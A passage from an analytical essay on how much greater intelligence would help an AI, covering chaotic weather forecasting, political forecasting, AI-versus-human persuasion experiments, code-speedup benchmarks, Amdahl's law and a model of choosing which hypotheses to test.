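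The same limit applies to requests. An engineer who receives the message "find a cheaper way to make this part" may return a design that the sender could never have specified. The engineer fills in the remaining details according to their own knowledge and aims, so the sender benefits only as far as that knowledge and those aims serve the sender's purpose.

The value of a longer message depends on how the payoffs are distributed. An *n*-bit message can select among at most 2^*n* outcomes. Suppose the payoffs of those outcomes are independent random draws and the sender knows which is best. If payoffs are normal, lengthening the message from 10 to 20 bits raises the expected payoff from 3.25 to 4.87 standard deviations above the mean. With the Pareto payoffs used earlier, the same change raises the expected payoff from 57 to about 1,800. A more capable helper can improve every outcome the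 message can select, so an agent with a very narrow channel may gain more from choosing its helper well than from sending longer instructions.

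## Weather, politics and persuasion

An agent with plenty of ways to act still has to know what its actions will lead to. Sceptics about superintelligence point to tasks where they think nobody could know much more than people already do. Weather forecasting is the classic example, and others are long-term strategy, political forecasting and persuasion.

### Why better data buys so little forecast range

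A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every τ days and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches a size E. A forecast that starts with an error of *e* then lasts

T = τ log2(E/*e*) days.

If forecast errors double every two days, data that are ten times more precise extend the forecast by 2 × log2 10 = 6.6 days. Data a thousand times more precise extend it by 20 days, and data a million times more precise by 40. Heninger and Johnson (2023) call these logarithmic returns in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They note that weather forecasts have improved roughly linearly over time, and guess that exponential growth in computing power has offset an exponentially harder problem.

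These returns diminish, but the formula has no ceiling. A forecaster who wants another month only has to start with a small enough error.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this is too optimistic, because small errors grow faster than large ones. Turbulent air contains whirls of many sizes. *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) describes his assumption that an error spreads to whirls twice as large in about the time a whirl takes to turn once. In the standard theory of turbulence, the speed of a whirl of size ℓ is proportional to ℓ^(1/3), so its turning time is proportional to ℓ/ℓ^(1/3) = ℓ^(2/3). Halving the size therefore multiplies the turning time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

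Suppose the last step, up to the largest whirls, takes 5 days. The step before it takes 3.15 days, the one before that 1.98, and so on. Even if the error starts in an infinitely small whirl, the steps add up to only 5/(1 − 0.63) = 13.5 days. The table compares this with a system in which every step takes 5 days.

| Times the forecaster halves the smallest whirl she can observe | Range if every step takes 5 days | Range with Lorenz's shrinking steps |
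|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days | 5 days |
| 2 | 10 days | 8.1 days |
| 3 | 15 days | 10.1 days |
| 5 | 25 days | 12.2 days |
| 10 | 50 days | 13.4 days |
| 20 | 100 days | 13.5 days |

*Predictability* explains that the slowest step makes up most of the sum, so the forecast horizon hardly depends on the size of the smallest whirls. Errors in those whirls may double within minutes, but the large-scale weather stays predictable for days.

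The result depends on how energy is spread over the scales. If the energy at wavenumber *k* (the number of waves that fit into a given distance) is proportional to *k*^(−*p*), the turning time of a whirl of size ℓ is proportional to ℓ^((3 − *p*)/2). With *p* = 5/3, the steps get shorter at smaller scales. With *p* = 3, small whirls have so little energy that they turn no faster than large ones, so every step takes equally long and the finite horizon disappears.

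### How far ahead the weather is predictable

The usual two-week estimate predates Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. They add that Lorenz's 1969 model is a poor guide to the exact number because it left out important processes, as he later acknowledged.

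Later estimates are somewhat longer. A 2019 study found that cutting today's errors in forecasts' starting conditions to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In simulations detailed enough to include individual storms, two nearly identical atmospheres stopped resembling each other after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of the random error, and these averages have shown skill up to about 23 days.

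Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they used the weather that followed to adjust each forecast's starting state until the forecast matched that weather as closely as possible. This cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In 61 cases where they fitted 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for practical usefulness for 27.5 days and kept some skill to day 33. They argue that such starting states should not exist if small errors make forecasts beyond two weeks impossible.

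Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the starting states were adjusted using the weather that followed. Accuracy achieved with hindsight does not by itself show that the weather was predictable. Each starting state did contain only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the weather it had to reproduce, so it could not simply store the answer. But the adjustments might have corrected GraphCast's own faults instead of errors in the weather data. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to another network, Pangu-Weather, its error on day four fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

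A follow-up made the result harder to interpret. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting state, separately for each of 36 forecasts. Adjusting the starting state had reduced the error over ten days by 79 per cent. Adjusting GraphCast reduced it by 76 per cent, and adjusting both reduced it by 80 per cent, so we can't tell from the fit which of the two was wrong. Even an adjustment with 1,536 free numbers, compared with 10.8 million for the starting state, cut the error on day ten by 71 per cent. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain whether their 30-day result reflects the atmosphere or overfitting, which means matching one particular outcome by coincidence.

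Another difficulty is that networks like GraphCast do not reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors that Lorenz's limit depends on. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked for this growth in four newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts, and concluded that they reproduce it poorly. Their evidence covers five days from a single starting date. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, three of the models began with errors that were already as large as they could get, so only the fourth could have shown rapid growth, and it did not.

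Vonich and Hakim suggest that the networks may be right that small errors affect large-scale weather only weakly. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They trained networks on a simple set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Small errors are known to grow rapidly in these equations. A network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, did not reproduce that growth, and it forecast the slow variables about seven times more accurately than a network given everything. A network can therefore fail to reproduce the growth of small errors even when it occurs in the system being forecast.

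Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that steps one hour at a time, small errors grow much faster, and forecasts are useful for only 2 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that the coarser networks learn the average effect of small-scale weather on large-scale weather without inheriting the fast-growing errors of the small scales. If so, AI is a better way to forecast within the limit, and its success does not show where the limit is.

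Even on the older estimates, the limit for useful forecasts is roughly one and a half to two and a half times Pangu-Weather's nine days, so the model is not especially close to it.

### From chaos to superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson, writing for the research group AI Impacts, conclude that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence. They point out that a task can leave little room to outperform people either because people already do it almost perfectly or because it is so hard that nobody could do it well. They place the prediction of chaotic systems in the second group.

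Heninger and Johnson then apply this to people. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. If the whole brain amplifies tiny uncertainties in the same way, even a superintelligence could not reliably predict what a person will do, and would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over anyone. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but they say nobody has settled how much it affects the brain as a whole.

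Even when successive improvements add less and less to forecast range, their value need not shrink. A farmer who needs ten dry days to bring in a harvest gains little when forecasts extend from seven days to eight, but a great deal when they extend from nine to ten.

An agent also may not need to know exactly what will happen. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems often stay predictable after the details become unpredictable, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at working them out. An insurer can set a profitable price without knowing which houses will flood. But in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

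Chaos can even make an agent more powerful. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it at each step and drop any whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. An error of one millionth grows about a million times in 20 steps, so an observer who knows the number to six decimal places cannot predict where it will be by then. But an agent that can change the starting number by up to one millionth can send it anywhere in that range. If the agent knows the starting number to within a billionth, it can choose the position at step 20 to within about a thousandth. An agent that can keep adjusting the number can start with less precise knowledge, as long as it observes the system fast enough to keep up with the growing errors.

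Steering real weather with small pushes would require an extremely accurate model and measurements of an enormous number of variables. But the sensitivity that makes a system hard to predict also lets a small push have a large effect, so proving that a system is chaotic does not show that a better-informed agent would gain little.

### Intelligence and long-term strategy

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman extend the argument from physics to business and politics. They divide work by how soon someone can judge the result. Engineers can check a bridge design before anyone builds it, but a company can judge its chief executive's ten-year strategy only after carrying it out. They expect AI to have a large advantage in the first kind of work and little in the second. They think large societies are chaotic enough that elaborate long-term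 plans are no better than simple rules of thumb.

The weather formula shows how this could happen. Suppose errors double every two days and two forecasters start with errors of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent of the maximum. After two days the errors are 2 and 0.2 per cent, so both forecasts are still very accurate. After 12 days they are 64 and 6.4 per cent, and the better forecaster is much more accurate. After 20 days both forecasts are useless. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions that are neither trivially easy nor impossible. But nobody has measured where that middle range ends for companies or countries, and greater ability would extend it to harder questions.

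They also argue that control of the future depends on whether an AI with long-term goals could beat people who have their own AI engineers and advisers. If strategy offers little advantage, an AI chief executive would not do much better than a human one with the same AI staff. Even then, a small edge can decide a contest, as it does between chess engines.

Barak and Edelman's main evidence comes from cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits, which Dal Bó and colleagues matched to later careers. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above the average man and economists 1.0. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 above average, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. They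 doubt that companies that pay their chief executives so much are overlooking cleverer candidates.

The test could not have shown an average that high. Its scale runs from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so even a group of only top scorers would average just two standard deviations above the mean. The leaders averaged well below that, so the basic observation stands. But chief executives' scores rose with the size of the company, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at the largest, the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence mattered less as decisions became more complicated.

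We would also see a moderate average if intelligence were one of many useful traits. Suppose success depends equally on 16 independent traits, and the people in the top 0.1 per cent overall become leaders. Their total score would average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, and their score on each trait would average 3.37/√16 = 0.84, almost exactly the figure for the heads of large companies. In this model, someone who was average in 15 traits but ten standard deviations above average in the other, a score no human has, would be in the top 1 per cent overall.

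When a sample covers only a small part of a trait's range, other differences hide the trait's effect, a problem called *range restriction*. Among professional basketball players, for example, height may be a poor predictor of who plays best, but a team no taller than the general population would lose badly. Critics of Barak and Edelman argue that all human planning ability may lie within a similarly narrow band. The model with 16 traits assumes that the benefit of intelligence keeps growing at the same rate beyond that band, and data on people cannot test this assumption.

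Barak and Edelman reply that they see no reason to expect a sudden change beyond the human range. They say only one threshold matters in computing. A machine that passes it can imitate any other, and its resources then limit it more than the design of its parts. They think people passed that threshold long ago. But this equivalence ignores how long the imitation takes. A person with enough paper could carry out a chess engine's calculations by hand, but at one position per minute, 60 million positions would take more than a century.

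### Forecasting politics

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor drew a testable prediction from their general view that chance limits human performance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

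Critics object that people are poor judges of how much of the world is chance. Before AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, the accuracy of such predictions had stalled at around 40 per cent, and someone could easily have mistaken this for a natural limit. AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. Critics also object that if people may use AI tools, any improvement in AI raises the human score as well. The prediction allows only simple tools, but there is no exact definition of which tools count as simple.

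The most systematic evidence on forecasting comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute uses to compare language models with members of the public and with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By mid-2026 the best models had passed the median member of the public but were still about 20 per cent behind the superforecasters. The institute expected them to catch up around mid-2027 if progress continued at its recent rate. According to reports in September 2026, an AI system won one of the seasonal cups on Metaculus, a website where people compete to give the most accurate probabilities for future events.

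The ForecastBench result fits the prediction for now, though the gap has been closing. The cup is weak evidence against it, because the winner of a large field usually benefits from some luck and a public competition does not test AI against a trained team with its own tools. ForecastBench and the cup also include questions outside geopolitics. The claim about teams of trained people with simple tools is therefore still untested.

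Catching up with superforecasters would not show that AI was close to the ceiling. Forecasters are often scored by the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the best possible forecast from the available information is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

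The first term is chance that nobody can remove, and the second is avoidable error. If *p* is 0.8, the best possible score is 0.16. A forecaster whose probabilities are off by 0.2 scores 0.20, and one who is off by 0.1 scores 0.17. The second forecaster's score is only 15 per cent lower than the first's, although her avoidable error is 75 per cent lower.

Suppose people score 0.20 and an AI scores 0.17. If the best possible score is 0.16, the AI has almost reached it, but if the best possible score is 0.05, the AI has closed only a fifth of the gap. We can't tell which is true from these two scores alone. The best possible score may also improve when forecasters can collect new information, for example by commissioning a poll.

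Average scores are a particularly poor measure of skill at predicting rare events. Prospect magazine reports that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain bad at predicting infrequent surprises such as political revolutions. Suppose one of 100 countries will have a revolution next year. A forecaster who gives every country a 1 per cent chance scores 0.0099 on average, while someone who knows which country scores 0. The difference would barely change a forecaster's place in a ranking based on many kinds of question, though a government might pay a great deal for the second forecast.

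### Persuading people

Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a child out of a toy knows how little a large advantage in intelligence can achieve. The best test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people.

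In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. A computer chose their partner at random, and nobody told them whether it was a human or an AI. Half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how many points further each group of human persuaders moved opinions than the control conversations did, and how many points further still the AI systems moved them.

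| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching may have helped, but the improvement of about one point could have been due to chance. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

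Speed is part of the explanation. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of about 1.7 either way. The restriction also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones.

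The tie at human speed might mean that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve with 50 words every minute and a half. But the AI had instructions to persuade by providing information, which suits long messages, and another strategy might do better with short ones.

When the AI writes at full speed, the reader's attention may soon limit how persuasive it can be. Tripling the number of claims from 12 to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 points. If that pattern continued, another tripling would add about 4 more. But the AI already wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes roughly 8 minutes to read at 240 words per minute. Three times as much would take 24 minutes, longer than most of the conversations lasted. A more capable AI would probably have to choose better arguments rather than add more, and the experiments don't show how much that would help.

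The fourth experiment measured the behaviour of 2,888 people. They received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, a second £1 bonus about four and a half months later showed no lasting effect from either. To have a lasting effect, a campaign might have to repeat the conversations, and nobody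 yet knows whether the effects would accumulate.

These results rule out the idea that expert persuaders are already as persuasive as possible in written conversation between strangers. They do not test Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing an opinion about policy does not amount to acting against one's interests. A donation costs the giver money, but at most £1, and someone who cares about poor children may be glad to give it. A direct test would have an AI and trained people try to talk others into, say, a bad investment, which would be hard to do ethically with stakes large enough to matter. The experiments also leave out speech, face-to-face meetings and persuaders whom the listener already trusts, where people may do better.

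## Code and laboratory experiments

An agent that cannot predict what will work can often find out by trying. How fast it learns then depends on how long each try takes. A programmer who changes a line of code may know within ten seconds whether the program runs faster, while a biologist who changes a gene in a mouse may wait six weeks for a result. If both run one test after another without a break, the programmer completes about three million tests a year and the biologist eight. The programmer can therefore make progress even if nearly every change fails. The biologist gains far more from choosing each test well, but even perfect choices don't shorten the wait for each result.

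### Making training code faster

Anthropic gives each new model the same programming task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026.

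If the original code took 100 minutes, the researcher's version would take 25 and Mythos Preview's less than 2. The highest possible speed was therefore at least 13 times what a good researcher reached in a working day. In May 2025, Opus 4 had almost matched a skilled person, yet both were far from the limit.

Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not apply to training real models. The human figure also reflects only a few hours of work, and a researcher with a month might go well beyond a speed-up of 4. Comparing models on the same task is more informative than the figure of 52.

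Gains on code that engineers have already tuned are much smaller. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the next round builds on the most promising ones. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up FlashAttention, a widely used component of language models, by up to 32.5 per cent. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide, which is a lot of computing but far less than a 52-fold gain.

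### Algorithms that people have studied for decades

Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in roughly 75 per cent of them and improved on it in 20 per cent. A match is hard to interpret because the known solution may be the best possible, or there may be a better one that both AlphaEvolve and mathematicians missed.

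AlphaEvolve also discovered several new methods for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

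Saving one multiplication in 49 is a gain of only 2 per cent, but the gain compounds on larger matrices. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can be split into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks, and each block can be split the same way, for six levels in all. The new method therefore needs 12 per cent fewer multiplications, since (48/49)^6 = 0.88. Extra additions and memory traffic can cancel that saving on a real computer. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the record for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14, but did neither for the other two.

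Theorists also study how the work grows for very large matrices. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes roughly *n*^ω operations, where the exponent ω is 3 for the school method and about 2.81 for Strassen's. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the product has *n*² entries. The table shows the best proven upper bounds since 2023.

| Year | ω is below | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.371866 | |
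| 2024 | 2.371552 | 0.000314 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | 0.000213 |
| 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.000162 |

The latest bound comes from Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They extended the search from about 25,000 adjustable numbers to 7 million and ran it with gradient descent, which lowered the bound by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the search program, bringing the total reduction to 0.000162. Even for million-by-million matrices, that reduction in the exponent would save only about 0.2 per cent of the operations.

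These gains may be shrinking because one technique is reaching its limits, rather than because the task has little room left for improvement. Dupont and colleagues note that every improvement in the past 40 years has relied on the laser method. Current proofs only place ω between 2 and 2.371177, and at the lower end a million-by-million multiplication would take well over a hundred times fewer operations than at the upper end.

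Practical problems can have more room for improvement than their mathematical versions suggest. The known route through nearly two million cities is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the transport company FM Logistic improved its already heavily optimised routes by 10.4 per cent. Google DeepMind chose its examples for their impact, so we cannot infer the typical gain from them.

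Fast testing also requires a check that a computer can run. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* points out that a mathematical discovery made by AI needs either a proof that a computer can verify or a human expert to certify it. A system that produces a thousand proofs in an hour does little to speed up research if an expert needs a week to read each one.

### Error-correcting codes and Shannon's limit

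Error-correcting codes are equally easy to test, but there is almost nothing left to find. These codes add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved that every noisy link has a capacity. Suitable codes can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any transmission rate below that capacity, but no code can do so above it.

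Suppose a link loses 10 per cent of the bits at random and the receiver can see which ones are missing. Its capacity is 0.9 message bits per bit sent. If engineers already have a reliable code that carries 0.89, greater intelligence can raise the rate by at most about 1 per cent.

In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues simulated a code that needed less than 1 per cent more signal power than the theoretical minimum for the link they modelled. The code worked on blocks of ten million bits, so codes for short messages could still be improved and decoding could still be made faster. But on the same link at the same rate, no better code could reduce the power by more than that 1 per cent.

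An engineer can also raise the limit that Shannon's theorem sets by replacing the link with one that has a better antenna or a wider band. In the standard model of a radio link, the capacity is *B* log2(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per second, where *B* is the bandwidth and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If the ratio is 15, each hertz of bandwidth carries 4 bits per second. Doubling the signal power then raises the capacity by 24 per cent. Doubling the bandwidth instead, at the same signal power, lets in twice as much noise but still raises the capacity by 54 per cent.

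### Amodei's limiting factors

In the laboratory, the obstacle is more often the wait for a result. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), the essay with the planes and pilots, asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence and lists five factors that limit them:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
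- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Chaotic systems are hard for anyone to predict.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects these factors to slow a very intelligent system severely at first. He thinks it would eventually find ways around most of them, though not around physical laws. For example, it could develop cell cultures that replace animal experiments or help build a larger particle accelerator.

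He then applies this to biology, imagining millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year.

This is consistent because the two tasks run into different limits. Suppose a line of research needs five rounds of experiments, each of which takes a year and depends on the one before. With enough laboratories, the copies could pursue a thousand such lines at once, but each line would still take five years.

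Amodei argues that intelligence matters in biology because about one major discovery a year drives perhaps more than half of all progress, and a small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly. He also notes that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

This evidence is suggestive but could mislead. Successful researchers attract money and staff, which also help them succeed again. We also remember the neglected idea that turned out to work, but not the many that looked just as promising and would have failed. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would still have had to distinguish the idea that would work from the others.

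### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job saves only the time that part takes. If a share *f* of a project's time goes on thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Take a 100-day project with 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting for tests. Infinitely fast thinking still leaves the 40 days of waiting, so the project speeds up 2.5 times. The table gives the overall speed-up for other cases.

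| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

When thinking takes 60 per cent of a project's time, making it ten times faster achieves most of the possible speedup. When it takes 99 per cent, going from 10 to 100 times faster thinking speeds up the whole project by a further factor of more than five.

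The same effect appears in software. AlphaEvolve sped up one important computation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, but Google DeepMind reports that total training time fell by only 1 per cent. If the faster version does 23 per cent more work per second, the computation had taken up about 5 per cent of training time. Making it infinitely fast would therefore have saved no more than about 5 per cent.

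The law also applies to organisations. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Human review of the code then became a bottleneck.

In drug development, testing takes up most of the time. Drugs take an average of 10.5 years to go from first human trial to approval, according to 2011 to 2020 figures from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group. If five years of research come before the trials, doing that research instantly would shorten the project from 15.5 years to 10.5, making it about 1.5 times as fast.

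Greater intelligence could increase the number of approved drugs much more than it could shorten the time each one takes. By the same figures, a drug entering human trials has about an 8 per cent chance of approval. An agent that could tell in advance which drugs would succeed would get about 12 times as many approvals from the same number of drugs entering trials. Patients would still wait about ten years for the first of them unless the trials became shorter.

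Amdahl's law also treats the number of tests as fixed. Suppose the 40 days of waiting in the earlier project consist of 20 tests of two days each. An agent that thinks instantly and needs only four tests finishes in 8 days, which is 12.5 times as fast as the original. To estimate the value of intelligence, we therefore need to know how many tests better choices can avoid.

### A model of choosing what to test

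Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a simple model of this. An agent faces a list of untested hypotheses, of which a share *r* is productive. A number β between 0 and 1 stands for its intelligence. With probability β, the agent picks the best hypothesis on the list. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. Its chance of choosing a productive hypothesis is therefore

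β + (1 − β)*r*.

If half of all hypotheses are productive, an agent with β = 0.9 has a 0.95 chance of success and an agent with β = 0.1 has a 0.55 chance, so the better agent is only 1.7 times as fast. It is 4.8 times as fast if one in ten is productive, and 8.3 times as fast if one in a hundred is. As *r* approaches zero, random picks almost never succeed, and the ratio of their speeds approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9.

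Luuk also ran simulations with 100 potentially useful hypotheses. Agents could test some of them only after confirming others, and the value of each depended on which others the agent had accepted. In most settings, he mixed in useless hypotheses. The table shows the average time an agent needed to make all the progress it could. Each test takes 1 unit of time in the first four rows and 100 units in the last two.

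| Setting | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 | Speed-up from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, 3 useless for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital, 9 useless for each real one | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with slow approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical, 9 useless for each real one | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
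| Physical, with slow approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Even the agent with β = 1, which always picks the best available hypothesis, needs 902 units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Nearly all of this difference comes from each physical test using 100 times as many units as a digital test, though the hypotheses also interact more strongly in the physical setting.

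In the rows with approvals, each of ten important steps takes 20 times as long as an ordinary test in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one. Digital approvals slow the agent with β = 0.9 by a factor of 4.9 and the agent with β = 0.1 by a factor of only 1.6. The better agent wastes little time on bad hypotheses, so waiting for approval makes up more of its total time.

Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff through physical inventions. Intelligence brings a large speed-up only when most hypotheses fail. Adding useless hypotheses in the second row raises the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5, but mainly because the weaker agent now takes more than four times as long. So a large speed-up doesn't necessarily mean the work finishes soon.

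Extra intelligence can still matter a great deal in the physical setting. If one test takes a year, the agent with β = 0.1 needs about 88 years and the agent with β = 0.9 needs about 10. Ten years is too slow for a takeoff within months, but the second agent would still compress most of a century of research into a decade, much as Amodei expects.

### What the model assumes

The cap of 9 follows from the definition of β. No agent can have a β above 1, so an agent that starts at 0.1 can become at most 10 times as fast, whatever the task. If people have a β of 0.001, the same formula allows a speed-up of up to 1,000. In Luuk's own simulations, an agent with a β of 0.9 was 77 times as fast as one with a β of 0.0009 in the digital setting and 82 times as fast in the physical one. Nobody has measured β for human scientists, so we can't use the model to estimate how much faster than people a superintelligent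 agent would be.

Agents at every level of intelligence also make roughly the same number of discoveries, about 9 to 12 in each setting, and reach about the same final result. They differ only in how long they take. The model leaves out hypotheses that only a more intelligent agent would think of, although these might be the most valuable.

The model also fixes the number of units each test takes, which Luuk calls its "strongest structural commitment". He argues that a new experimental method is itself a hypothesis that someone has to test at the old, slow pace. But the agent has to do that only once. In the physical setting, the agent with β = 1 runs about nine tests at 100 units each. Suppose it first uses 300 units to develop a method that cuts each test to 10. The nine tests then take 90 units, and the total falls from 900 to 390. With ninety tests, it would fall from 9,000 to 1,200.

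Better test design can also reduce the number of tests needed by an agent that has no idea where the answer lies. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A technician who mixes drops from half of the samples and tests the mixture learns which half contains the virus, and by repeating this she finds the sample in 10 tests. Her β is zero because she cannot guess the right sample better than chance, but she needs only about a fiftieth as many tests. Luuk argues that richer tests like this one would not change his results much, because the agent with β = 1 already wastes almost no tests. His argument holds for an agent that knows the answer beforehand, but not for real researchers, who have to find it.

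Laboratories can also run tests in parallel. If they tested every available hypothesis at once, the bad ones would cost money but add no time, and an agent with a poor β and a large budget could keep up with a brilliant one. Luuk replies that parallel testing cannot shorten a chain in which each test depends on the last, and that it requires resources and permission. If a project needs 12 discoveries and the longest such chain has four, unlimited laboratories cut the time from 1,200 units to 400. Going below that requires faster tests or a way to skip a step in the chain.

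### Simulated tests and better instruments

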